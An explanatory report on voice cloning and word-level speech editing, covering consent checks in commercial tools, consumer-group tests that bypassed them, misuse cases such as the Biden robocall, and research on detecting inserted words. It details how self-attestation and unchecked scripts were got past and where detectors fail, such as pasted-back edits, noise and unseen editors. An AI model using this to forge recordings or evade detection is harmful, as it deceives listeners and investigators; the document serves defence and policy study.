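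For edits that don't need the speaker's approval, Descript relies on rules about content. Its terms prohibit material that is "deceptive, false, misleading, or fraudulent", along with impersonation and cloning without consent, and the company can delete content or close accounts. Removing "not" from a sentence to mislead someone would therefore break the rules, even though the software allows it. But Descript can act only if it finds out, and under the terms these content rules give outsiders no right to sue, so a guest whose words were changed would need some other legal claim.

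### Three hard cases

The answers to these questions can come apart from each other, and from whether the edit misleads anyone.

| Case | Did the speaker allow the clone? | May this person use it? | Did the speaker approve the words? | Does the edit mislead listeners? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A podcaster corrects a wrong date | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| A producer rewrites a guest's answer | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, unless the producer tells them |
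| A speaker alters a recording of themselves for an investigator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Descript is aimed at podcasters, and the company gives "updating a date" as an example of an edit. A podcaster who mistakenly said that a company was founded in 1989 can change the year to "1998", and few listeners would feel cheated to learn of the correction. It would be different if the podcaster had predicted that a bank would fail in March, it failed in May, and the podcaster changed the month and then boasted about the forecast. That edit also changes one word, in the podcaster's own voice and with their full approval, but listeners would be relying on the recording as proof of what the podcaster said before the bank failed.

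The producer's edit, however, goes beyond what the guest consented to. Suppose the guest read the consent statement so that the producer could repair mistakes, and the producer then changed "I did not approve the second payment" to "I did not approve the first payment". The clone is authorized, the producer has access and the voiceprints match. All of Descript's checks could work, and the podcast would still have the guest saying something they never said or agreed to. The producer may even believe they are correcting a mix-up between the payments. They could call the guest to check, but the software doesn't require it.

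In the last case, the speaker on the payment call said "I did approve the second payment". They have their own copy of the recording, so they type in "not" and hand the file to an investigator. The speaker is the one deceiving people, so there is no other voice owner to protect. They would also find it easy to make the clone. In the University of Melbourne's *Is your voice really your voice?*, a blogger who tested Descript read out the required phrases to create an "AI Debbie", typed a sentence and had the audio about a minute later.

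A stricter consent check would not stop this speaker, who would honestly pass it. The investigator needs to know whether the speaker said those words on that call, and a record of consent is not evidence either way.

### When does an edit make a recording fake?

Zhang and colleagues hold that nobody can tell a harmful edit from the sound alone. They think a defense system needs to catch an edit only when somebody relies on the recording without knowing about the edit, the edit violates what that person trusted the recording to be, and harm follows. A fraudulent phone call that secretly changes the speaker's identity therefore needs flagging, while a podcast that openly corrects a speaker's delivery does not, even though both contain partially edited audio.

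This test sorts most of the cases sensibly. The corrected founding date passes because listeners wanted the right date. The doctored forecast and the investigator's recording fail. The test also explains why deleting "not" can be worse than generating a new clause. A listener who relies on a recording as a record of what someone said no longer has an accurate one, whether a microphone or a model produced the sound.

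Zhang and colleagues list consent among the factors that decide whether an edit is harmful, but leave it out of their three conditions. If the producer told the audience that the software had rewritten the guest's answer, nobody would be deceived, but the guest could still object to the use of their voice for the new words. It seems better to treat this as a separate wrong against the speaker, which consent guards against. Disclosure protects listeners from being deceived by anyone who edits the recording, including the speaker.

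The requirement of harm is more debatable. An investigator who spots the inserted "not" in time may suffer no harm, but the edit was still an attempt to mislead, and a useful system should flag it. The person making an edit also can't easily predict the harm it will do. The producer who "fixed" the guest's answer may not know that a court case depends on which payment the guest approved.

According to Partnership on AI's *How Respeecher enables creative uses of its voice-cloning technology while preventing misuse*, Respeecher's greatest obstacle was telling audiences about a synthetic voice without spoiling a film or another creative work. The industry framework it was following had no guidance on balancing these aims. Documentary makers and journalists have much less excuse for not disclosing synthetic speech, because a presenter can say which words are synthetic.

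### Should the speaker approve every edit?

Toolmakers can object that they can't be expected to police changes in meaning. Deleting "not" may be dishonest, but it may also be a repair. If the speaker said "I did not, sorry, I did approve the second payment", cutting the false start gives a cleaner and equally true sentence. Today's language models could probably tell that deleting a "not" reverses a sentence, but they couldn't tell from the transcript alone which version matches what happened or what the speaker meant. A ban on removing negatives would block honest repairs and miss many dishonest cuts, since deleting "only after the lawyers objected" can distort an answer just as badly.

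This objection is right about software making the judgment, but it is weaker against a design that leaves the judgment to the speaker. Descript could send the guest a list of changes to their words, with the old and new versions side by side, and block the export until the guest accepted them. The guest would quickly notice a missing "not", and the company wouldn't have to decide what any sentence meant. Descript already marks some deletions and generated words inside a project, so part of the necessary record exists.

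The guest would have to approve each edit with a click or a signature. Hugging Face's consent check has the speaker read aloud instead, but if the guest read the new words aloud for every edit, the producer could use that recording and wouldn't need a clone.

Reviewing every edit would take time. An hour of conversation can easily contain hundreds of small cuts, and a guest shown the full list will probably press "accept all". A shorter list would get more attention. It could leave out deleted "um"s and show only typed words, moved passages and deletions that might affect the meaning, such as cutting "I guess" or "I suppose". A podcaster who works alone would see no list.

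Requiring a speaker's approval for every deletion would be a bad rule for news. A minister who gives an embarrassing answer shouldn't be able to veto its broadcast, or insist that the program keep ten minutes of evasion around it. Journalists cut interviews without asking, and audiences generally expect them to shorten what people say without changing what they meant. But a reporter has no good reason to make an interviewee say words they didn't say, so requiring approval for words added by typing would hardly hinder honest journalism.

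The BBC's edit of Donald Trump's speech would have complied with such a rule, because every word was Trump's. A newsroom rule on synthetic speech alone would not have covered it either. To catch such edits, an editor has to compare the finished version with the full recording to see whether the cuts changed the meaning, so the newsroom has to keep the original. Publishing that recording with the report would let the audience make the same comparison.

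The investigator would need the original recording too. A speaker who types "not" into their own recording will approve the change, and anyone who wants to avoid an approval step can export the file and finish editing it in another program. Requiring approval for each edit would mainly help people like the podcast guest, who trust somebody else with their voice and want to know what they will be heard saying.

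## How have the consent checks fared in tests and in cases of misuse?

Testers have got past most of the consent checks they tried. In 2025 Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, easily cloned an employee's voice with four of six commercial tools. In 2026 another consumer group found that Speechify, one of the four, asked users to read a script but didn't check whether they had. The best-known cases of misuse are clips generated from scratch, so they are weak evidence of how often people add words to real recordings.

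### Six products and one employee's voice

Consumer Reports published the results of its test in March 2025, in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* Two months later, the group's director of technology policy explained the method to a US Senate subcommittee in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Brookman, 2025). The researchers chose six companies that offered free or cheap tools and had a range of safeguards. They then tried to clone a colleague's voice from publicly available recordings, as a stranger could.

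The prices in this table come from NBC Miami, which carried NBC News's report on the study.

| Product | Consent check | Price of a clone | How the check fared |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Self-attestation | $5 | Did not stop the researchers |
| Speechify | Self-attestation | Free | Did not stop the researchers |
| PlayHT | Self-attestation | Free | Did not stop the researchers |
| Lovo | Self-attestation | Free | Did not stop the researchers |
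| Resemble AI | Live recording | $1 | Failed, but the clone was poor |
| Descript | Spoken consent statement | Free | Hardest to falsify |

Resemble AI's check was meant to ensure that the speaker was present, but it could not distinguish a live voice from a recorded one. IT Brew reports that the researchers did not find the resulting clone "compelling", so the check may have spoiled the sample even though it let the impostor through. This partial failure explains why press accounts give different counts. NBC counted five products with safeguards that were easy to bypass, while Consumer Reports criticized four for lacking basic safeguards.

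Descript did best because it requires a recording of the voice owner reading particular words. Consumer Reports pointed out that a clone made with another service could read them instead. This weakness matters less than it seems, because anyone who can fake the recording can already put false words in that person's voice, and would gain only a more convenient editor by getting past Descript's check.

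Descript asked for much less evidence about the user. Like Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, it required only a name, an email address or both to open an account. Consumer Reports wants companies to collect credit card details too, so that they can trace fraudulent audio to a customer. A charge of $1 or $5 deters almost nobody, but it may help identify the customer.

The study was small, and Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that it relied partly on companies' own accounts and that some companies did not reply. The researchers picked the six to show a variety of practices, so "four of six" is not an estimate for the whole market. They also used only one employee's voice, so the study can't show whether a check works better for some speakers than for others. But the finding about self-attestation hardly needs a larger sample, because anyone can pass the check by ticking a box.

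The companies that responded defended their safeguards. Resemble AI told NBC it had "robust safeguards" against impersonation. According to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*, ElevenLabs listed customer screening, a voice captcha and a system that blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures. It also said it was adding signed data about the origin of its audio. The researchers only had to tick a box, which suggests that the captcha did not apply to the kind of clone they made.

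Blocking famous voices protects only the people on the block list. In May 2024 a British-American nonprofit tried to clone the voices of eight politicians with six popular tools. Michigan Public (2024) reported that ElevenLabs blocked the American and British politicians but generated the voices of the continental Europeans, including Emmanuel Macron and Ursula von der Leyen. The list may be longer now, but it still won't include an office worker whose only recorded speech is a phone call.

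### What happened to the six products

New customers can no longer buy voice generation from PlayHT or Resemble AI. Meta bought PlayHT in July 2025 and the service closed at the end of that year, according to *Top 7 PlayHT alternatives in 2026*, published by its competitor ElevenLabs. Resemble AI stopped selling voice generation to new customers in August 2026.

ElevenLabs still relies on self-attestation for instant clones, while Descript still requires a spoken statement. In October 2026 Fora Soft, a software company, put ElevenLabs' cheapest plan with instant cloning at $6 a month. ElevenLabs has a stricter rule for professional clones, but it doesn't help someone whose voice a stranger has copied with an instant clone.

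Speechify has changed its consent checks more than once. In March 2025, Consumer Reports found that it required only self-attestation. By 2026, its website for creators, Speechify Studio, also showed users a script to read aloud.

### The script that Speechify did not check

The Consumer Federation of America (2026), an association of consumer groups, announced on July 27, 2026, that it had asked federal and state authorities to investigate Speechify. UCLA law students had helped it test the product. They opened free and paid accounts, then cloned the voice of a private person and that of a public figure who had not licensed it.

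In tests reported in Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), Speechify Studio accepted recordings that did not match the script, and it did not establish that anyone was speaking live. Users could upload a file instead of recording. They then had to type a name and tick a box, and the testers found no sign that Speechify verified either.

This process looked much like Descript's spoken consent on screen, but it was only self-attestation. The complaint calls the script a false safeguard. But Speechify may have wanted the script only to collect a useful range of sounds, as Descript does with its sentences about the Earth. Even so, a person asked to read set words before cloning a voice could reasonably assume that the software checked for them.

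The testers also tried to find out whether Speechify would refuse to generate obvious fraud. They entered messages based on known scams, including:

- a parcel service demanding a small unpaid fee
- a boss who was stuck in a meeting and needed gift cards
- a tax official threatening criminal charges
- a frightened grandchild asking for $5,000 in bail.

Speechify generated every one, in both its own voices and cloned ones. The testers then cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and had the clone read the message from a 2024 robocall that had impersonated him. Studio's form required users to declare that they were not submitting a politician's voice, but nothing enforced the declaration. A clone made in the paid service also worked in Speechify's free one.

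An advocate wrote this complaint to persuade regulators to act, and it describes two cloned voices rather than a systematic trial. It doesn't compare Speechify with its rivals, which may be no better. But the central finding is simple, and Speechify could easily refute it if it were wrong. The company is not known to have answered the complaint publicly, and according to the complaint, it didn't answer Consumer Reports' questions in 2025 either.

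Seven weeks after the complaint, Speechify introduced its one-time phrase and voice comparison for business customers whose own software creates clones. The timing doesn't prove that the complaint prompted the change. The change may not fix what the testers found, because they used Speechify's own websites. If Studio adopted the same check, a recording of the wrong words would fail.

### Whole clips, not altered ones

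People misused ElevenLabs' software almost as soon as they could try it. In early 2023, users of the message board 4chan posted clips imitating celebrities, including one in which a voice like the actress Emma Watson's read from *Mein Kampf*. Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse* reports that the company was considering asking for payment details and identity documents, and manually reviewing every cloning request. Two years later, Consumer Reports' researchers had to pay, but ticking a box was enough to get their clone.

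In the most famous case, in January 2024, voters received an automated call shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary in which a voice like President Biden's discouraged them from voting. Brookman says a political consultant and a magician made the voice with ElevenLabs. The consultant, Steve Kramer, admitted to organizing the calls and was fined $6 million. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone services, also outlawed AI-generated voices in scam robocalls. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges in June 2025.

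By 2024 ElevenLabs was blocking Biden's voice, but the Speechify testers could produce the same message in 2026. A determined user can switch to another company when one tightens its rules.

The victim in the second case was not famous, so no list of public figures would have protected him. That same January, a recording spread in which the principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland seemed to make antisemitic remarks and racist remarks about Black students. Police said the school's athletic director had faked it with voice cloning software. The two had previously discussed the director's poor performance at work. In April 2025 the director entered an Alford plea (a guilty plea that doesn't admit the act) to a charge of disturbing school operations and was sentenced to four months in jail.

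Both recordings were wholly generated. Neither began as a real phone call or conversation that someone then altered.

Scam calls are much more common, but it is hard to know how many involve a clone, because a frightened listener can mistake a stranger for a relative and the victim seldom has a recording that an expert could examine. The calls can be very convincing. Consumer Reports collected accounts from people who had received calls in what seemed to be a relative's voice. One had spent more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence work and still believed a caller who sounded like a nephew. Another was so sure of a grandson's voice that a bank teller's warning made no difference.

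Official figures don't show how often voice cloning is misused. The Consumer Federation of America cites losses of $3.5 billion to impostor scams in 2025, but that total includes scams with no cloned voice. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) says the US Federal Trade Commission, which collects the reports, has no specific data on voice cloning. The agency's figures therefore can't show how often someone has inserted a word into a genuine recording, either.

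None of the cases described here is a confirmed insertion, but that is weak evidence that insertions are rare, because they would seldom be discovered. A robocall reaches thousands of people, and the supposed speaker can deny it at once. An altered recording of a business call might reach only one investigator, and the speaker may remember the conversation but not the exact words. To expose the change, someone has to suspect it and have the original for comparison. The BBC's edit of Donald Trump's speech was easy to check because the full speech was public.

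Most fraudsters also have little use for inserting words into an existing recording. Someone pretending to be a grandchild in trouble needs a voice that can say anything, and has no genuine recording of the emergency to alter. Insertion is more useful to someone who has a recording that others trust and wants to change one fact in it. That is more likely to happen in a workplace dispute, a divorce or a contract case than in a mass scam, and many of those disputes never reach the news.

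### Models that anyone can download

The consent checks in commercial services don't apply to people who run a speech model themselves. When Meta announced Voicebox in June 2023, it published a paper and audio samples but withheld the model and its code because of possible misuse. VoiceCraft's developers released their model in 2024 despite the risk of fraud, to help other researchers develop defenses.

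Meta kept Voicebox from forgers by not releasing the model, but similar tools soon followed. VoiceCraft appeared about nine months after Voicebox and could also replace words in a recording of a speaker who was not in its training data. F5-TTS, released later in 2024, uses the same basic combination of infilling and flow matching as Voicebox. Meta had published its method, so other teams could build on it without the model. Meta could have delayed them much longer only by keeping the research secret, but then people working on detection would have known less about what was coming.

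A company that doesn't release its model can later restrict or end access to it. Biometric Update noted in 2025 that Microsoft and OpenAI had held back voice tools from wider release for fear of misuse. OpenAI now lets eligible customers clone voices, with a consent check, and it could tighten the rules or stop. When PlayHT closed, its customers lost their voice clones, and when Speechify changed its rules, it cut off the old method for every business customer on the same day. A team that has released its model can't do this. If VoiceCraft's developers deleted their download page, every existing copy would still work.

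Hugging Face proposes adding a consent check to open models. This would help developers who want to offer cloning responsibly, but a dishonest developer can remove the check.

VoiceCraft's release may still have done more good than harm. Researchers can use it to make as many test fakes as they like and know exactly which words are synthetic, which they could not do with a model that Meta kept private. But the benefit depends on detectors improving as a result, whereas forgers can use the model immediately.

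### Are commercial checks worth having?

A skeptic can argue that these checks are futile because forgers can download a model or pick a service that only requires a ticked box. Honest users still have to put up with scripts, failed matches and waiting periods, and strict companies lose customers to lax ones, while the number of fakes stays the same.

However, Brookman told the Senate that in the vast majority of the cases in his testimony, scammers used commercially available tools instead of making their own. His claim covers fake reviews and images as well as voices, and investigators probably find it easier to identify a commercial tool than a private copy of an open model. Still, it suggests that many offenders use whatever is easiest. The makers of the Biden robocall used a well-known company's product, and a check that stopped them might have made them give up, or at least delayed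 them until after the primary.

How much a check deters someone depends on how many clones they need. If it adds an hour of work per clone, a gang that wants to imitate 1,000 people's relatives would need 1,000 extra hours, which may well make the scheme unprofitable. Someone who wants to change "second" to "first" in the payment call, perhaps to avoid losing their job or a lawsuit, would need one extra hour. They would probably accept the delay, or use the hour to get an open model running.

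Misuse of commercial tools can also be easier to trace. Brookman's testimony cites an analysis in which the security company Pindrop identified the speech software behind the Biden call within days. Once investigators know which company's software made a clip, they can ask that company for customer records, which don't exist for an open model. Those records may not identify the user if they contain only an unverified email address. Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* asks regulators to investigate cloning companies with weak safeguards, which could give those companies a reason to keep better records.

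Tracing works best against conspicuous fakes, which somebody is likely to report. Automatic filters for phrases common in scams, another measure that Consumer Reports recommends, also work best against conspicuous fakes. A good filter could have stopped the fake tax official and the grandchild asking for bail, but an ordinary false sentence such as "I did not approve the first payment" contains nothing that would trigger it.

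The checks are therefore useful, mainly against careless or large-scale fraud. They would be more useful if every company adopted them, because forgers who can't get past Descript's consent statement can currently make a clone at a service that requires only a ticked box. If those services also checked for consent, these forgers would have to run an open model, and some would give up.

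## Can listeners or software find the inserted words?

Listeners usually can't find an inserted word, but software trained on similar recordings and on edits from the same program often can. It may do little better than guessing when the edits come from a different program.

### Listening for an edited word

In Adobe's 2017 test, listeners who knew that a computer might have changed a word still accepted 57% to 76% of VoCo's edited sentences as original. Neural editors have since made such edits harder to detect.

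When Peng and colleagues released VoiceCraft in 2024, they asked 64 people to compare edited clips with the original recordings and say which sounded more natural. They collected five answers for each of 310 pairs. Listeners preferred the original 43.6% of the time and the edited version 40.3%, and called the rest a tie. If the answers were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The edited version did about as well for deletions, where listeners preferred it in 40.8% of comparisons, as for insertions, where they preferred it in 39.1%. On a five-point scale, people rated the originals slightly higher, at 4.17 against 4.03.

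VoiceCraft's edits sound natural, but people may be able to spot them. These listeners weren't looking for edits, and someone might notice an odd word but prefer the clip that contains it.

*Detecting the Undetectable* describes a more direct test. Seventeen listeners rated 60 clips from 1 (certainly edited) to 5 (certainly untouched). A third of the clips were original, a third had a synthetic word pasted in, and a third had a word infilled by a re-creation of Meta's Voicebox. The infilled words were harder to spot than the pasted ones. The researchers show the scores only in a chart, and the size of the difference is uncertain because there were so few listeners.

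In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 American listeners to mark the suspicious parts of 20 clips, each more than ten seconds long. Five clips were genuine, five were fully synthetic and ten were partly synthetic. Listeners could replay them as often as they liked. In the partly synthetic clips, they marked 29.3% of the synthetic time and, wrongly, 11.4% of the genuine time. In the fully synthetic clips, they marked only 8.3%. Erscoi and Kinnunen think the genuine speech helped by giving listeners something to compare the fake speech with.

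A changed "second" in the payment call would be harder to find than these edits, which were cross-faded splices rather than infilled words. The study's accuracy figures also imply that about half the audio in the partly synthetic clips was synthetic, and the listeners knew they were looking for fakes. They still missed most of the synthetic speech, while rating their confidence at 71.5% on average.

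The most quoted figures come from Alali and Theodorakopoulos's *Partial fake speech attacks in the real world using deepfake audio* (2025). They played ten clips to 148 native English speakers and asked whether each was real, fake or partly fake. To make the partly fake clips, they replaced a word or two by hand with speech from a voice clone. Listeners correctly chose "partly fake" only 16% of the time for unfamiliar voices and 17.5% for Donald Trump's, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

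Those percentages understate how well the listeners did, because someone who answered "fake" had also noticed a problem. The full set of answers is more informative.

| Clip | Listeners who answered "real" | "Fake" | "Partly fake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, unfamiliar voice | 23% | 61% | 16% |
| Edited, familiar voice | 68% | 14.5% | 17.5% |
| Fully cloned, unfamiliar voice | 56.5% | 29.5% | 14% |
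| Fully cloned, familiar voice | 15% | 69.5% | 15.5% |
| Genuine, unfamiliar voice | 53% | 23% | 24% |
| Genuine, familiar voice | 76% | 12% | 12% |

People accepted edited clips of unfamiliar speakers much less often than the genuine clip, so they did hear a difference. They accepted edited clips of Trump, though, almost as often as the genuine one. Knowing a voice helped people reject a full clone but seems to have made them more trusting of an edit, perhaps because they correctly recognized the real speech around the false word. If so, the colleague on the payment call who knows the speaker may be the easiest person to fool. But each row covers only one or two clips, so an unusually good or bad splice could explain the pattern.

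The same people watched real videos in which Alali and Theodorakopoulos had replaced a few spoken words without changing the picture. On average, 69% called the edited videos real, the same share as for the one untouched video. Seeing the speaker's face up close helped only a little.

### Listening for a whole cloned voice

Fully synthetic voices have had more study. *Warning: Humans Cannot Reliably Detect Speech Deepfakes* (2023) reports that 529 listeners spotted 73% of the fakes, with no difference between English and Mandarin. *Human perception of audio deepfakes* describes a later experiment in which 54 native speakers of Spanish and Japanese classified 80 clips as natural or artificial and got 59% right. They tended to call clips natural, and they did better in their own language. The 73% covers only fakes, while the 59% covers every answer, so the lower figure isn't evidence that clones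 improved between the studies.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) cites an analysis of 56 studies that found people's ability to detect deepfakes inconsistent and often too poor to rely on. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports a large game-based study in which native speakers did better than others, older people did worse, and experience in information technology made no difference.

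The Spanish and Japanese listeners mostly judged by intonation, rhythm, breathing and laughter. These cues may expose a minute of cloned speech, but they are little help in finding "first" in the payment call. The word lasts half a second, contains no breath, and takes its rhythm from the real speech on both sides.

### What detection software measures

Matt Lewis, the security researcher who commented on VoCo in 2016, thought that a bank's voice-recognition system might detect differences that people miss. Alali and Theodorakopoulos found little support for this. They had 14 people register their voices with Amazon's Alexa, then replaced "Alexa" or "my voice" in a recorded command with cloned speech. Alexa recognized all 14 people. Amazon's cloud service for identifying callers accepted between 37% and 98% of partly fake clips, depending on the speech generator. Such systems are built to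 identify the speaker, and most of the speech in an edited clip comes from the real person.

Developers train a detector by giving a neural network many genuine and fake recordings, and it learns to give the fakes higher scores. A whole-recording detector gives each file one score, while localization software scores every short slice, usually 20 or 160 milliseconds long, to find the altered portions. An inserted word such as "first" that lasts half a second fills 25 of the 20-millisecond slices.

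As with the voice match in a consent check, someone has to choose a detector's threshold, and a stricter one gives fewer false alarms but misses more edits. The equal error rate is the detector's error rate at the threshold where both mistakes are equally common. If a detector scores 1,000 genuine recordings and 1,000 edited ones and makes 30 mistakes of each kind at that threshold, its equal error rate is 3%. Random guessing gives 50%.

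Researchers find this threshold after the test, when they know which recordings are fake. An investigator has to set one in advance and may choose a worse one.

A detector trained only on fully synthetic speech can miss a short edit. *Toward Fine-Grained Speech Inpainting Forensics* (2026) reports that leading whole-recording detectors gave a near-zero probability of being fake to recordings in which 2% to 7% of the speech was fake. A half-second word makes up 5% of a ten-second clip.

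### Old detectors and new edits

Until recently, most test collections of partly fake speech contained spliced recordings. The best known, PartialSpoof, replaces random segments of real sentences with synthetic speech. *PartialEdit* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether software trained on such splices could detect edits made by neural speech editors.

They took recordings of 108 people reading sentences aloud and had a language model change a word in each transcript. For example, "Please call Stella" became "Please ignore Stella". Four speech-editing tools then made the same changes in the audio: VoiceCraft, SSR-Speech and two versions of Audiobox, a successor to Voicebox. Each tool produced 43,358 edited sentences.

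These editors pass the whole recording through a codec, so the researchers kept two versions of each edit. One was the editor's direct output, and the other was the original recording with only the new word pasted in from that output. They trained the same detector on different sets of fakes and measured its equal error rate on whole recordings.

| Fakes used in training | Tested on older splices | Tested on neural edits, direct output | Tested on neural edits, pasted back |
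|---|---|---|---|
| Older splices (PartialSpoof) | 2.55% | 12.95% | 23.72% |
| Neural edits, direct output | 14.54% | 0.13% | 27.59% |
| Neural edits, pasted back | 23.06% | 0.41% | 2.14% |
| Older splices and pasted-back edits | 3.00% | 0.64% | 2.61% |

The detector trained on splices made about nine times as many errors on the pasted-back neural edits as on splices. Training on neural edits instead fixed this problem, but the detector then did nearly as badly on splices. Training on both kinds worked almost as well on each as training on that kind alone, so developers can fix this weakness for a known editor by adding its output to the training data.

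Pasting the new word back, which any audio editor allows, made all of these detectors less accurate. Software that predicts listeners' ratings also scored the pasted-back clips higher, at 3.80 to 3.90 out of 5, compared with 3.53 to 3.71 for the direct output. The real recordings scored 3.88.

### Joins and codec traces

Older detectors fail mainly because they learned to find splices, and infilling removes much of the evidence that a splice can leave. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 survey of partially edited audio lists these clues, including an abrupt change at the boundary and mismatches in the background noise or in the hum of the electricity supply.

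The experiments in *Detecting the Undetectable* support this explanation. Its best detector, trained on cut-and-paste edits, correctly classified 99.6% of recordings when the fakes in the test were also cut-and-paste, but 86.8% when they were infilled. Training on infilled edits and testing on pasted ones reduced accuracy to 67.3%. In both cases, the detector had apparently learned to recognize features specific to one editing technique.

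Codecs also leave traces in edited speech, but these can mislead detection software. In one *PartialEdit* experiment, software trained with untouched recordings as the genuine examples had to locate the words that SSR-Speech had changed. Its error rate was 3.57% on pasted-back edits, where only the new word had been through the codec, and 47.14% on the editor's direct output, where every word had. The software had probably learned to treat codec traces as the sign of a fake, which didn't help it locate the changed words when the whole sentence carried those traces.

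The researchers then used real recordings that had been through a codec as the genuine examples. The error rate fell to 5.30% on direct output but rose to 10.73% on pasted-back edits. To tell whether a word was spoken, an investigator therefore needs software that ignores codec traces in unchanged words. Otherwise, the software might label an entire genuine recording as fake just because it was compressed with a neural codec.

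### Finding the word, and recognizing a new editor

Training data affects how well software locates the inserted words as much as it affects how well software detects that a recording was edited. *PartialEdit* trained software on the output of each of four editing tools in turn and tested it on all four. These error rates are for 20-millisecond slices of audio.

| Trained on edits by | VoiceCraft | SSR-Speech | Audiobox-Speech | Audiobox |
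|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoiceCraft | 3.80% | 3.61% | 6.79% | 7.75% |
| SSR-Speech | 6.50% | 3.57% | 9.17% | 9.33% |
| Audiobox-Speech | 22.35% | 20.86% | 0.11% | 0.14% |
| Audiobox | 16.32% | 15.32% | 0.17% | 0.11% |
| All four | 4.07% | 3.30% | 0.18% | 0.16% |

SSR-Speech is built on VoiceCraft, and the two Audiobox models are also closely related, so detection software trained on one model in either pair works well on the other model in that pair. Software trained only on Audiobox works poorly on VoiceCraft and SSR-Speech.

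Even a low error rate per slice adds up over a long recording. Software trained on all four editors had an overall error rate of 2.77%. In a ten-minute call with one altered word lasting half a second, it would wrongly mark about 17 seconds of genuine speech. An examiner could ignore isolated marks and look for a cluster the length of a word, but wrong marks can also form clusters.

Newer work is less encouraging. For *SPADE*, Tseng, Fursule and colleagues (2026) made partly fake recordings in 12 languages with five speech generators. The English recordings use everyday speech rather than sentences read in a studio. Software trained on PartialSpoof had error rates of 42% to 52% across the five generators, about as accurate as guessing. Software trained on recordings from all five had an average error rate of 7.71%.

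To simulate the arrival of a new editor, the researchers left one generator at a time out of the training data. The software's error rate rose from 4.62% to 37.73% on F5-TTS, the open flow-matching model, and from 1.16% to 18.58% on VoiceCraft-X, a multilingual relative of VoiceCraft. Training on several generators didn't reliably prepare the software for a new one.

Unfamiliar languages usually raised the error rate less. Software trained on English fakes from one generator had an error rate of 0.31% in English, under 2% in most of the other languages, and 14.81% in Chinese. The length of the edit also mattered. Software trained on short English edits had an error rate of 5.86% on short edits in Spanish and 27.48% on longer ones, because it had learned what short edits were like.

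Noise is a particular problem for recordings like the payment call. The best detector in *Detecting the Undetectable* had an F1 score of 92.9 for locating infilled speech in clean audio. (F1 combines the share of altered audio that the software finds with the share of flagged audio that really was altered, and 100 is perfect.) Saving the file as an MP3 lowered the score to 86.4. Background noise a little quieter than the voice cut it to 44.2, and noise louder than the voice cut it to 25.4. Even in the loudest noise, the detector was still 86.5% accurate at identifying whether a recording contained an edit. The developers hadn't trained it on noisy audio, and doing so would probably help.

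### Deletions leave nothing to mark

*PartialEdit* tested only substitutions and notes that finding deletions needs a different method. Localization software marks slices of sound as genuine or altered, so if someone cuts "not" from "I did not approve the second payment", there are no slices of the missing word to mark.

A neural editor may still leave a trace, because it regenerates some of the audio around the cut. Fursule, Nallaguntla and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Partial-Edit Deepfake Localization*, rechecked the PartialEdit transcripts and found that some edits had in fact removed or added words. They trained new localization software on the VoiceCraft and SSR-Speech edits and sorted its errors by type of edit. On 160-millisecond slices of audio, the better of the two versions had error rates of 2.06% for substitutions, 3.32% for insertions and 4.81% for deletions.

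Deletions by SSR-Speech were the hardest to detect. The other version had an error rate of 10.38% on them, compared with 2.28% on VoiceCraft's deletions. Fursule and colleagues don't know why, though SSR-Speech may regenerate less audio or join it more smoothly. Results differed little when an edit reversed the meaning of a sentence, as one would expect of software that works on sound.

VoiceCraft was the easier of the two editors to detect in this study, but the hardest of the five for the software that Tseng and colleagues trained on all their generators. The two studies used different recordings and detectors, so a ranking of editors from one test may not hold in another.

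*Unifying Speech Editing Detection and Content Localization via Prior-Enhanced Audio LLMs* (Xue, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tests a language model that accepts sound as well as text. Ordinary localization software first scores each word for how likely it is to have been edited. The language model takes the recording and these scores and writes a sentence naming the words it predicts were added, deleted or changed. It has to infer deleted words from the words around them.

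The model's equal error rate for deciding whether a recording had been edited was 8.37% on a test that included deletions and two editors absent from the training data. Without the suspicion scores, the rate was 35.80%, so reasoning about the sentence isn't enough without evidence from the sound. The model also detected unfamiliar edits better than older methods did. After training only on PartialSpoof, its error rate on the neural edits was 19.08%, compared with 38% to 51% for four older systems.

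Guessing a missing word works best when the sentence seems incomplete without it. "I did approve the second payment" is a complete sentence, so the text gives no sign that a "not" was removed. The deletions in this test also came from neural editors. A plain cut made in a waveform program leaves no generated sound for such a model to find, so the examiner must go back to looking for a jump in the background noise or the electrical hum.

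### Guessing from the transcript

Some language models can find false words surprisingly well without audio. In *Can LLMs Help Localize Fake Words in Partially Fake Speech?*, Zhang, Thebaud and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to mark the false words in PartialEdit's sentences from the transcripts alone. It had an F1 score of 83.6, which rose to 90.8 when the audio was added.

The model could do this because another language model had written the edits and overused certain words. That second model was instructed to change the meaning, and it often replaced something pleasant with something unpleasant. The most common false words in the training data included "ignore", "bad", "terrible" and "rejected", so the first model learned that a "terrible" in these transcripts was probably fake.

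A model that used only sound showed a similar pattern. When the researchers tested a version trained on PartialEdit on another dataset, it flagged the word "silver" most often. "Silver" wasn't common among the fakes in its training data, but nearly all of the word's individual sounds were common there.

These patterns don't carry over to other people's edits. A model trained on both sound and text from AV-Deepfake1M, a large collection of altered videos, had an F1 score of 97.5 on that collection but 0.09 on PartialEdit, where it labeled nearly every word real. A forger who changes "second" to "first" isn't following either collection's pattern. A detector might also wrongly flag the word "terrible" when a speaker really did call a meeting terrible.

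High scores are less trustworthy when all the fakes in a collection come from one set of instructions. A fairer test would include edits written by people with different aims, such as changing a name, a date or an amount of money.

### What a flag is worth

*PartialEdit* reports a best error rate of 2.14% for detecting pasted-back edits. The chance that a flagged recording was edited also depends on how common edited recordings are.

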